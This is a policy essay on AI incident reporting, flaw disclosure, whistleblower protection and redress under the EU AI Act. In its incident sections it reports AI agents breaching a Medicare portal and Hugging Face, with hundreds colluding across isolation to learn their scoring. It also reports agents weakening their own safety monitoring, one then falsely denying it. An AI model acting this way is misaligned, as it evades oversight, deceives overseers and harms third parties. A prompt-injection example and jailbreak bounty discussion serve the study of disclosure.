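The European Commission consulted on guidance for Article 73 between 26 September and 7 November 2025. According to CADE's *EU opens consultation on AI incident reporting rules* (2025), the draft explained the definitions with examples, described how the duty fits with other reporting laws, and was meant to be consistent with the OECD's work. CADE, a civil society project, urged consumer and rights groups to respond so that the rules would protect individuals and communities as well as companies and regulators. CADE gave August 2026 as the start date, but the EU later agreed to delay parts of the act, which may have pushed that date back.

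*AIAL's comments for Targeted stakeholder consultation on the Commissions Draft Guidance* (Pandit, 2025) is a detailed response from the AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin. It goes through the consultation's questions one by one, and is longer than the version the lab submitted because the official form had an "extremely short character limit". Such a limit is a bigger problem for a group that wants to explain why a definition misses certain people than for a company that wants one word of it changed.

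The people most likely to notice harm also have no part in the Article 73 procedure, which starts when the supplier or deployer becomes aware of an incident. A rejected applicant, for example, can complain to the authority under a different article, but would first have to suspect that software was responsible.

### How public databases collect cases

Most public knowledge of AI incidents comes from the press. Members of the public can suggest cases for the AI Incident Database, and editors review each one before adding it. They accept allegations and near misses, so an entry doesn't prove that a company did anything wrong. Researchers then label the cases by harm, purpose and cause of failure. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor automatically identifies incidents and hazards in coverage by well-known news outlets, though the OECD plans to let people submit reports directly. An early survey by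 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found only two organisations actively collecting incidents from the public, journalists and watchdogs.

Collecting incidents from press reports favours events that make good stories. A chatbot that insults a celebrity will produce dozens of articles, while a hiring screener that wrongly rejects 3,000 warehouse applicants may produce none, because the applicants don't know about one another. Famous companies also attract more coverage than obscure vendors, and a database built from large news outlets will miss harms in places those outlets rarely cover.

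Trends are also hard to interpret. Bloomberg Government reported that incidents in the OECD's database rose by almost 50% between April and October 2025, but people also used AI more over those months, and journalists probably wrote about it more. Nobody can tell from the count whether AI became more dangerous per use, which is the figure McGregor wants, without knowing how many people used each kind of system.

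### What follows an incident, according to the press

In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) used three incident collections, the AI Incident Database, the OECD's monitor and AIAAIC, to study what happens after an incident. They began with 9,705 entries, each represented by one news article. A language model extracted the responses mentioned in the articles, and the team classified 6,893 entries.

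They started from Saeri and colleagues' taxonomy of safety measures and found that it missed much of what the press reported. They added four categories:

- corrections and restrictions, such as withdrawing a product;
- legal, regulatory and enforcement action;
- financial and market measures, such as compensation;
- avoidance and denial.

The new categories accounted for 36.9% of the labels from the AI Incident Database, 37.1% from AIAAIC and 41.9% from the OECD's monitor. Between 76.9% and 80.5% of the classified entries included at least one of these categories. The older taxonomy lists what an organisation should do to manage risk, so it is poorly suited to classifying lawsuits against the organisation or blanket denials.

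Popchanovska and colleagues treat denial as harmful in itself because it delays the information that regulators and courts need to reduce the danger. That is persuasive when the company is at fault, but some accusations are false, and a company has to be able to say so.

The percentages reflect news coverage more than corporate behaviour. The press is more likely to report a lawsuit than a vendor quietly lowering a threshold and notifying a few customers. The study also uses one article per entry, so it can miss responses that came after the article. Popchanovska and colleagues warn that they didn't check whether companies carried out the measures they announced or whether the measures worked. If enough companies provided SAFE's 90-day updates, the updates would be useful evidence of whether companies carried out their measures.

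### The Medicare breach under six schemes

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government didn't find out until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

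The table applies six schemes to these facts, as if each had covered OpenAI and the portal. The European row uses the AI Act's separate rule for the most capable general-purpose models, because Article 73 covers only high-risk systems. Under that rule, developers must report serious incidents to the European AI Office without undue delay. A code of practice allows two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

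| Scheme | Would the breach be reportable? | Who would hear, and when? | What would the public learn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE draft | Yes, as unauthorised access to another organisation's system | The portal's operator as soon as possible, and SAFE within four business days | A preliminary account within 30 days, where appropriate |
| OECD form | Yes, as an incident if it caused harm or violated rights, and otherwise probably as a hazard | Whichever authority adopts the form, with no common deadline | Whatever that authority publishes |
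| The Future Society's recommendations | Probably only through a voluntary channel, given the minor effects | A regulator or trusted intermediary, if OpenAI chose to report | Perhaps anonymous lessons |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Perhaps, as evidence of a dangerous capability | Other member companies | Nothing |
| EU rule for general-purpose models | Only if the harm was serious or the breach violated fundamental rights law | The European AI Office, within two to 15 days | Nothing automatically |
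| California's SB 53 | Probably not, without deaths, injuries or a catastrophic risk | Nobody | Nothing |

SAFE gives the best result for the Australian government, because it is the only scheme in the table that expressly requires the developer to tell the organisation whose system the agent entered. If OpenAI had discovered the breach by the end of June, a confidential report would have been due under SAFE by early July, about two months before the government found out. But membership is voluntary and OpenAI hasn't joined.

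The deadlines also depend on when a company learns of an incident. A developer that found a June breach while searching old logs in late August could report it in early September and still meet a 15-day limit. Short deadlines therefore need to be paired with a duty to monitor agents and keep records. Kara recommends specifying which data frontier developers must preserve, and wants more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever was running it. Better tracing would have helped the portal's operator, who might otherwise have seen only an unknown visitor.

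### OpenAI's published cases

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute published OpenAI's statement that it was still "improving and iterating on" its procedures for AI safety incidents. In September 2026 OpenAI released six new cases of misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developer or user intended, and a framework for reporting it (Wheatley, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*, 2026). By 16 October it had published 19 cases, most from May or June (Fortune, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...*, October 2026).

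OpenAI discloses more than most companies, including cases that reflect badly on it. On 20 October it described two in which its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI admitted that it had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026). It would probably have left out that admission if it had wanted only good publicity.

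Still, OpenAI chose which cases to publish and when. Readers can't tell whether the 19 published cases are all the serious ones or a tenth of them, and a delay of several months is too long for anyone who needs to change a password. Comparing OpenAI with a competitor that has published two cases would also be unfair, since the competitor may have looked less carefully.

### METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in

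OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Mboizi reports that Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI got in touch. Justin Philip Flores, a reader commenting on Accascina's article, dates the containment to 16 July and OpenAI's public disclosure to 21 July. Those five days were shorter than the months-long delay in the Medicare case, but OpenAI had less choice about whether to disclose because Hugging Face already knew.

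METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) then found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been communicating, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation scored them rather than stealing the answers.

The finding about motive shows why an outside inquiry can be worthwhile. Agents that want to know how they are being scored could cause trouble in almost any test, whereas if they had mainly wanted the answers, protecting the answers better might have seemed enough. Hugging Face couldn't have established the agents' motive from its own records, because the evidence was largely in their reasoning and messages.

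Kara says the voluntary investigations of recent incidents produced concrete lessons but left important questions unanswered because their scope was limited. The GovAI brief proposes requiring an independent investigation of any sufficiently serious incident or near miss. Developers would also have to plan repairs, someone would check that they made them, and the lessons would be shared with the rest of the industry.

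Existing reporting laws left gaps. California officials said the Hugging Face break-in didn't meet the state's threshold for a mandatory report. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but the EU doesn't require an independent investigation or the routine sharing of lessons with other developers. LawAI, a legal research institute, doubted that existing state laws covered a recent security incident that caused limited financial loss and no injuries. It objected to requiring a basic report only when several disputed conditions are all met, including that a model's conduct counts as deception. An engineer can establish within hours that an agent entered someone else's server, but deciding whether the agent's behaviour shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe could take months. By then the report would be of little use to the server's owner.

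### Confidentiality and lawsuits

The usual argument for confidential reports is that engineers will write more honestly if competitors and journalists can't read them. NASA's experience supports this, but some of it won't transfer to AI. Thousands of pilots fly similar planes, so NASA can protect a pilot's identity by removing the name before publishing a report. Only a few companies run the most capable agents, so if a report said that an agent run by "a large developer" had entered a national health portal, readers would know which company it meant. SAFE may have to choose between publishing a useful account and protecting the member's identity.

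Victims shouldn't have to wait for that choice, because they need to know within hours or days what the agent reached and which passwords to change. The public account can wait until the developer has fixed the vulnerability, since publishing earlier might help someone else exploit it. So the draft's separate deadlines for notifying victims and publishing the account are sensible.

Companies also fear that a report will become evidence against them. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Bloomberg Government that reporting could lead to litigation, and favoured a narrower system for critical incidents. Jeanmarie replied that a well-designed system reduces this risk. A company that took part in shared monitoring, studied other companies' failures and improved its product would have documents showing that it had acted reasonably.

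Jeanmarie's reply works for a company that fixes the problems it reports, but Thierer is right about a company that doesn't. If the screener's vendor reports age bias in March and is still selling the same version in October, the March report shows that it knew about the bias. This is a weak argument against reporting, because the penalty in a lawsuit would be for the seven months of inaction.

A company benefits from not reporting an incident only until someone else finds out. Ben Colman, who runs the deepfake detection company Reality Defender, pointed out in the same article that security failures tend to become public eventually. Hugging Face noticed its intruders without OpenAI's help, and California sued OpenAI over the attack in November 2026 even though the state's reporting law hadn't applied. Bias is much easier to hide than a break-in, so the vendor of the screener has more to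 gain from staying quiet than a developer whose agent has just triggered another company's security alerts.

Kara would test safe harbours that reward early and candid reports. Aviation law offers a model for limiting them. US law bars the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports from civil suits for damages, but injured passengers can still sue and prove the same facts with other evidence. A similar rule could keep the vendor's incident report out of court while leaving rejected applicants free to use the vendor's test results and emails and the employer's hiring records.

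## Reports from outside researchers and employees

A company may not notice a problem with its AI system, or may prefer not to report it. Outside researchers can find the problem by testing the product, and employees may see it in test results, emails and meetings. Both can report it without waiting for the company to disclose it, but researchers who do so may lose their accounts, and employees may lose their jobs.

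### What a flaw report contains

In 2025 more than 30 researchers, led by Shayne Longpre of MIT, proposed changes to how flaws in AI systems are reported. Longpre called existing practice "a little bit of the Wild West", according to MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws*. Some people emailed the developer and never heard back, while others posted the flaw on social media. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025) lists the proposal's three parts: a standard report form with rules of good conduct, protection for researchers who follow those rules, and a Disclosure Coordination Center that would track known flaws and what developers did about them.

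*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source software version of the form that accepts reports about any general-purpose AI system. The paper defines a flaw as conditions or behaviour that allow a violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. This definition includes faults that haven't harmed anyone yet.

Suppose a researcher discovers that an instruction hidden in a code file makes the coding agent from the earlier examples send passwords to a stranger. The same trick works on two rival agents. The report would go roughly like this:

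1. The researcher answers three questions. Has the flaw already caused harm? Could someone with bad intentions use it? Does it involve child sexual abuse material? If the last answer is yes, the tool refuses the report and explains which authorities to contact, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime.
2. The researcher identifies the affected products. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they also need the version and the means of access, such as a website or another company's app.
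3. The researcher describes the flaw and its effects, rating the severity for individuals and for society separately. Subtle misinformation may do little to one user but a lot of damage across millions.
4. Optional questions ask for the steps that reproduce the flaw, supporting evidence, and whether and when the researcher plans to publish.
5. The tool suggests developers, security agencies and incident databases that should receive the report, and the researcher chooses among them.

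The reporting form has up to 30 questions, of which only six are compulsory. This was a compromise between researchers, who wanted a short form, and developers, who wanted enough detail to find the fault. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 existing systems and found that their forms had between seven and 53 fields, and that only three systems allowed anonymous reports.

The fifth step is meant to get the report to the two rival developers. Developers rarely share reports with competitors, so a researcher would otherwise have to contact each developer. Notifying a dozen organisations could take a day or more, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026). A coordination centre could also let organisations subscribe to topics. In an example from *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), Meta would receive every report tagged "Llama 3.3", and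 a government agency would receive every report tagged as affecting cybersecurity.

When Zhu and colleagues released the tool in July 2026, it could send reports to only a few organisations. For the others, it produced a file and a list of addresses. Receiving a report does not oblige a developer to act on it.

### How AI flaws differ from software vulnerabilities

For about three decades, security researchers have reported software vulnerabilities through an organised procedure in which the finder tells the maker privately, allows time for a fix, and then publishes. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee argue in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) that this procedure needs changes because people expect AI models to make mistakes. For example, one missed message is normal for a spam filter, but a simple method that lets anyone get past it reveals a flaw worth reporting.

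A biased hiring screener is harder to report than the password leak, because one rejected applicant doesn't prove bias. Suppose the screener passes 42% of younger applicants and 31% of equally qualified older ones. A researcher using the usual statistical test would need about 300 fictitious applicants in each age group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The vendor may also have changed the model before it reads the report, in which case nobody can reproduce the result.

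Cattell and colleagues propose that developers state in advance what a model is for and what it shouldn't do. A flaw would be unexpected behaviour outside those limits. An independent panel would settle disputes, since a vendor could otherwise dismiss a valid report by saying that the tool's error rate is within normal limits. Organisers tried a version of this in 2024 at DEF CON, a hacking conference, where participants submitted statistical evidence and a panel mediated disagreements.

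Some security specialists think the differences are exaggerated. At a workshop in October 2024, Casey Ellis, founder of the bug bounty company Bugcrowd, said finding vulnerabilities in AI is very similar to finding them in software. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) also quotes Lauren McIlvenny of Carnegie Mellon University, who said secure development practices would have prevented about half the vulnerabilities she had seen in AI systems. They are probably right about the password leak, which security teams already know how to handle. Age bias is different because most of the work is establishing that the flaw exists.

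Deadlines for fixes are also easier to set for software. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon, normally publishes a vulnerability 45 days after first contacting the maker, and Google's security researchers usually allow 90 days. AI has no such convention. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) ask for a limited embargo with "reasonable time" to fix a jailbreak (a technique that gets round a model's safeguards), but don't give a number of days. Google has said that such fixes need long-term work across disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. One solution would be to set two deadlines, a short one for a temporary block and a longer one for retraining the model.

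### The case for a safe harbour

A researcher who sends 600 invented applications to the hiring screener may well break the vendor's terms of service, and the vendor could close the researcher's account or threaten to sue. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) argues that fear of such responses discourages useful research. It asks major developers to promise not to take legal action over good-faith safety research (a legal safe harbour) and not to suspend the accounts of researchers who do it (a technical safe harbour).

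Developers' access programmes are a poor substitute because the company chooses who gets in. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) found no major developer that offered comprehensive protection to outside evaluators. According to CyberScoop, the US Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would no longer seek charges under the main federal hacking law for good-faith security research. Companies can still sue researchers or close their accounts. At the 2024 workshop, Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group, said the law should also explicitly protect research on bias and harmful outputs, which may not count as security research.

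HackerOne, which manages programmes that reward people for finding faults in software, published standard terms for AI research in January 2026. Companies that adopt them promise to refrain from legal action against the researcher, grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and support the researcher if a third party sues. HackerOne (2026) says the promise covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls. So an employer that rents an AI hiring screener probably couldn't authorise a test of the vendor's model.

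HackerOne also says that a company shouldn't decide alone whether a researcher acted in good faith, or withdraw protection afterwards. Anthropic, one of its customers, offers weaker protection in its bug bounty terms of May 2026, which cover researchers who make a good-faith effort "in our sole determination". A researcher who embarrasses the company therefore depends on its judgement for protection. But Anthropic does promise to acknowledge reports within three business days, and it lets researchers tell other organisations about similar faults in their products.

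### What companies accept

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18% mentioned AI risks. The policies that discussed AI usually accepted reports of model theft but seldom of jailbreaks or hallucinations. Most of the public incidents in their sample involved harmful content, so researchers have the fewest official channels for reporting the most common kind of public incident.

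The two developers with the most developed channels for jailbreaks have different rules for different dangers:

| Programme | What it accepts | Who can report | What the researcher can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's main bug bounty | Faults in infrastructure and code, not jailbreaks | Anyone outside US-sanctioned countries | Details, once Anthropic confirms in writing |
| Anthropic's model safety bounty | Jailbreaks, including for chemical and biological weapons | Accepted applicants who sign a non-disclosure agreement | No jailbreak, even a fixed one, without Anthropic's consent |
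| Anthropic's cyber jailbreak programme | Jailbreaks that get hacking help from Fable 5 | Anyone | Findings, once the two sides agree on timing |
| OpenAI's biology bounty | Jailbreaks that defeat safeguards on biology questions | Accepted applicants who sign a non-disclosure agreement | Nothing the agreement covers, including findings |

In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for abuse and safety risks that aren't security vulnerabilities. In April, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* offered $25,000 for a single prompt that would get answers to all five of its test questions.

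Barton-Cooper finds jailbreaks, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed the company now called SpaceXAI about a jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits keeps some companies from answering.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that researchers should keep dangerous prompts and outputs secret. But they want confidentiality agreements to let researchers report a flaw to governments and other affected developers, and describe it in general terms after it is fixed. These exceptions seem easily justified. If a jailbreak works on four companies' models, an agreement that lets only one of them fix it makes the public less safe. They also want an independent clearinghouse to grade the severity of each report, because a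 developer that boasts about its safeguards has a reason to call a successful attack minor.

### Would a safe harbour protect misuse?

Companies suspend accounts to stop people from using their models to write malware or build weapons. A safe harbour for researchers might make companies hesitate to do this, because a criminal who lost an account could claim to be a researcher.

Supporters of a safe harbour usually reply that protection depends on conduct. HackerOne's definition requires testing in a way designed to avoid harm and using the results mainly to improve security, and it excludes extortion, so a criminal who sells a jailbreak gets no protection. A safe harbour also doesn't require the developer to remove its filters, and *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* argues that better protection for researchers need not make misuse worse.

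This works better for lawsuits than for suspensions. A company decides whether to sue after an investigation, but its software may have only seconds to decide whether to block an account that is asking about nerve agents, when a careful researcher looks much like a terrorist. A university could vouch for researchers in advance, or an independent reviewer could hear their appeals quickly. Either would still let the company block an account before investigating, which seems right for the most dangerous subjects. The hiring screener has little potential for misuse, so its vendor has a much weaker excuse for banning the researcher.

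### The Right to Warn letter

Outside testing can't show that managers saw a bad result and released the product anyway, so evidence of that has to come from someone inside the company. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Weeks earlier, journalists had revealed that departing OpenAI employees risked losing equity they had already earned if they criticised the company. OpenAI then dropped that condition.

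The letter asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. They would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or take away earned pay or shares because of it.
2. They would provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. They would support open criticism, including in public, as long as employees protect trade secrets.
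4. They would not retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The fourth principle is the most controversial, because the employee would decide when the other channels had failed. The letter says that employees should avoid revealing confidential information unnecessarily and should first use an adequate anonymous channel if one exists. A company could still reasonably worry that a mistaken employee would publish details that help an attacker. The second principle would make such cases rarer, since an employee who can privately reach a competent outsider has less reason to go to the press.

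In 2025 a coalition led by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that supports insiders at AI companies, asked for less than earlier campaigners had. It called on frontier developers to publish their internal whistleblowing policies and evidence that the policies work. The Future of Life Institute had found that July that only OpenAI, among the companies in its safety index, had published its full policy. Publishing a policy takes little effort and lets employees, journalists and rival companies compare the rules. But it doesn't show whether anyone dares to use them, so figures on reports and complaints of retaliation would be more informative.

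### Legal protection in 2026

Ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report illegal conduct. They may already protect an engineer at the hiring vendor who reports age discrimination to a regulator, because the discrimination is illegal. But the letter's signatories worried about dangers that no law yet forbade.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has barred frontier developers from retaliating against employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. But these protections cover only employees whose job involves managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Contractors and other employees, such as salespeople, would have to rely on other laws.

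From August 2026, the European Union's general whistleblower directive covers breaches of the AI Act, and the European AI Office opened a confidential reporting tool in November 2025. The directive also protects some public disclosures, for example when authorities fail to act in time. In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 to protect employees nationwide who report serious AI dangers, even if nobody has broken a law.

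### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. A week later the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups denying that they had mishandled sensitive information, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

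OpenAI responded the next day that an investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, but didn't say what information was involved. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reported both accounts.

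The dispute partly concerns METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak said OpenAI's stated reason for firing him was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. The letter said Balesni worked with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable, and had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

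Outsiders can't judge who is right without seeing the messages. A company can invite an evaluator and still limit what employees send it, and it may have good reasons to punish someone who shares information such as customers' data. But if Korbak's account is accurate, OpenAI dismissed someone over contact with an evaluator it had asked for help, without explaining what was wrong with that contact. Other employees would then have to guess what they may say. The three wrote that they feared the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement inside the company. That could happen even if OpenAI's decision was justified.

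California's law would probably not protect employees who report to METR, because it covers only reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. The Right to Warn letter's second principle, by contrast, includes an independent organisation with the relevant expertise among the recipients of reports. The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions for embedded evaluators include one-to-one conversations with staff, but employees also need written rules on what they can share, and someone other than their managers to hear disputes about it.

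### What each channel offers

| Channel | What it can reveal | Protection for the person reporting | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher to developer | What the released product does | Whatever the developer has promised | Usually nobody, beyond the developer's own commitments |
| Researcher to coordination centre | The same, and which other products share the flaw | Perhaps anonymity, but no defence against a ban | The centre passes the report on, and developers decide whether to fix the flaw |
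| Employee to company | Unreleased models, ignored tests and internal decisions | Strongest for safety staff at frontier developers in California | The company, which owes monthly updates if it is among the largest |
| Employee to regulator | The same | Strongest when the law covers both the employee and the danger | The regulator decides whether to investigate |
| Employee to outside evaluator | The same, to someone able to test the claim | Mostly the company's promises | Nobody, though the evaluator may be free to publish |

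Reports from researchers and employees are more useful together. An engineer could reveal that a vendor's own test in March found that its hiring screener favoured younger people, but might not know whether a later update had removed the bias. A researcher who tested the screener with 600 invented applicants in October could show that the bias remained, but not that the vendor knew about it. A regulator with both reports would have good grounds to open an investigation and demand the vendor's records.

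## Explanation, appeal and compensation for people harmed

A regulator with good evidence from a researcher and an engineer might make the hiring screener's vendor remove the age bias. That would help future applicants but not someone the tool rejected last spring. She needs redress, meaning what a person can obtain after being harmed, such as an explanation, a corrected decision or money.

Redress usually takes five steps: the person learns that AI was involved, obtains reasons, gets someone to reconsider the decision, complains to an outside body, and obtains a remedy. Someone who never learns that software scored her application is unlikely to take any of the later steps.

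### One applicant under two proposals

Suppose a 58-year-old woman in an EU country applies for a warehouse job. The employer's screening software gives her a low score, a recruiter glances at the score, and she gets a rejection email that evening.

Under a typical industry proposal, a rejected job applicant might not learn that AI was used to screen her. ITI's framework asks companies to tell end-users that they are dealing with AI, but the end-user of a hiring screener is arguably the recruiter. If the employer also has a compliance programme like the one CIPL describes, it will have some way of handling complaints, and a manager might review her application. The company decides whether to offer this review, who conducts it and what she can get from it. If the manager confirms the rejection, the process ends.

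She would get much further under EDRi's *Artificial Intelligence Act Amendments*, a working draft that European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, wrote with eight partners:

1. **Notice.** The employer tells her that it uses an AI system and what the system is for. It also tells her where to find more information and how to request an explanation.
2. **Reasons.** If she asks, the employer explains the outcome in plain language. It names the data that mattered most and the group in which the system placed her. It also says whether people in similar circumstances got the same result, and how much a human was involved.
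3. **Reconsideration.** The draft contains no right to a fresh decision by a person.
4. **Complaint.** She complains to a national authority, or a public interest organisation does it for her. The authority must investigate and tell her the outcome within three months. If it doesn't, she can take the authority to court.
5. **Remedy.** She can sue the employer and receive compensation for financial or other damage that a breach of the AI Act caused.

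The gap at the third step is surprising because EU data protection law, the GDPR, already lets people contest some decisions and ask for human intervention. But these rights apply only if the decision was solely automated, so the recruiter's glance might be enough to exclude her from them. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice narrowed that exclusion by ruling that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A court could apply the same reasoning to a hiring score, but she would probably need a lawyer to test that argument.

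A right to human review is worth little if the reviewer simply approves what the software did. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants the person overseeing an AI system to have the authority, competence, time and independence to change its decisions or stop it, according to the human rights group ICAAD. A recruiter with 400 rejections to check in an afternoon doesn't have enough time. Having the reviewer read the application before seeing the score would also help.

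The comparison with similar applicants is the most useful part of the proposed explanation because it could reveal bias that is not visible in a single case. It is also the hardest part to provide. A small employer may have had no similar applicants, in which case the vendor may have to search other customers' records.

If the employer has to pay compensation, the person harmed does not need to work out whether the employer or the vendor was at fault. The employer can try to recover the money from the vendor, but a small employer with a bad contract could end up paying for a fault it had no way of detecting.

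### The 2021 statement

The draft put into legal language several demands from *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights*, a statement written by EDRi, Access Now and eight other groups. It had 114 signatories when it came out in November 2021, and 123 later. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act that April without any rights for the people AI systems affect. The proposal would have required chatbots to identify themselves as AI, but it wouldn't have required employers to tell applicants that software was scoring them.

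The signatories wanted everyone affected by a high-risk system to be notified, and any decision taken with AI's help to be explained, even if a person made the final choice. They also wanted a right not to be subject to banned or non-compliant systems, and an effective remedy for individuals and groups. Public interest organisations could complain without naming a victim, and their complaints would trigger an investigation. In hiring, for example, a trade union may notice a pattern across several employers long before any one applicant suspects it.

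Deployers would also have to record each use of a high-risk system in a public database, including whom it affected and the results of an impact assessment. A job applicant could then look up an employer that had failed to notify her.

### What became Articles 85 and 86

In *Towards an AI Act that serves people and society*, Iwańska, Skoric and colleagues (2024) credit civil society with getting rights to complain and to receive an explanation into the final Act. They work at the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, which signed the statement, so they are partly describing their own side's success, but they are frank about its limits.

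| What the groups asked for | What the AI Act contains |
|---|---|
| Notice to people affected by high-risk systems | A duty on deployers to inform them, with exceptions for law enforcement |
| A detailed explanation, including a comparison with similar people | Article 86: an explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| An investigation and an answer within three months | Article 85: a right to complain, but no right to a decision on the complaint |
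| Complaints by public interest groups | Yes, because anyone can complain under Article 85 |
| Compensation from the deployer | No |
| Public registration of every high-risk use | Public-sector deployers only |

Article 86 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to explain AI-assisted decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person and that the person believes have harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. If an AI tool scores a job applicant and she is rejected, the employer using the tool owes her an explanation even if a recruiter was involved in the decision. She would learn what part the score played, but perhaps not that the tool had rejected most applicants of her age.

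Article 85 lets people report a violation to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that checks products on sale, even if the system never affected them. The authority has to take complaints into account in its work, but Iwańska and colleagues point out that it doesn't have to issue a decision on them. They suggest lobbying national authorities to tell complainants what happened, because otherwise our applicant might never learn whether anyone had read the complaint.

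Vendors might resist giving explanations by claiming that the scoring method is a trade secret. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on a similar argument about a credit check. It held that people subject to an automated decision are entitled under data protection law to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to their data. A company that claims secrecy must show the material to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation. This seems fair for hiring tools too, since an applicant needs to know why she failed and can be told that without being given the code.

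### What the 2026 amendments changed

The European Union's amending regulation, often called the AI Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026. It did not change the wording of Articles 85 and 86, but it made both less useful.

The high-risk rules for hiring tools will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* explains that the technical standards companies needed to demonstrate compliance weren't ready. This is a decent reason to postpone requirements on accuracy or data quality. But Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* confirms that the delay also covers the duty to tell people that a high-risk system is involved in a decision about them. Employers could do this without a technical standard, for example by adding a sentence to a job advertisement.

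Article 86 is outside the chapter that the EU postponed, so the right to an explanation has formally applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that decide which systems are high-risk are in the postponed chapter. An employer could therefore argue that it does not have to explain its decisions until December 2027, and a court may have to decide whether that is right.

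The exemption for older products is a longer-lasting problem. The high-risk rules will cover a system already on the market before the deadline only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Selling one copy in time exempts later copies of the same model, so a vendor could sell version 4.3 once in November 2027 and still sell it to new customers in 2029. Organisations using an exempt system are free of almost all of the Act's duties, apparently including the duty to explain. Two applicants rejected on the same day could therefore have different rights because one employer's software was older. Public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026) also warns that the exemption encourages companies to rush products out before the deadline.

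The amendments make it harder for others to help people harmed by AI systems. National bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, must now go through the market surveillance authority to request documents created under the Act. These bodies keep any power they have under other laws to ask companies directly, so the effect will vary by country. Vendors that decide their own tool isn't high-risk must still register it publicly, but no longer have to publish their reasons or the countries where they sell it. In *Open Letter* (2026), Amnesty International, Access Now and 38 other organisations objected to both changes, without success.

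The European Commission's AI Office has opened an online form for Article 85 complaints, but our applicant probably can't use it. According to the Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*, the form accepts only complaints about systems that the AI Office supervises. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, explains that these are mainly systems from the developer of the underlying model, or its corporate group, and systems built into very large online platforms. A small vendor's screener built on another company's model fits neither category. She would have to complain to her national authority instead, and *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* acknowledges that enforcement depends on countries designating and funding those authorities properly.

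### Judging a company's own complaint channel

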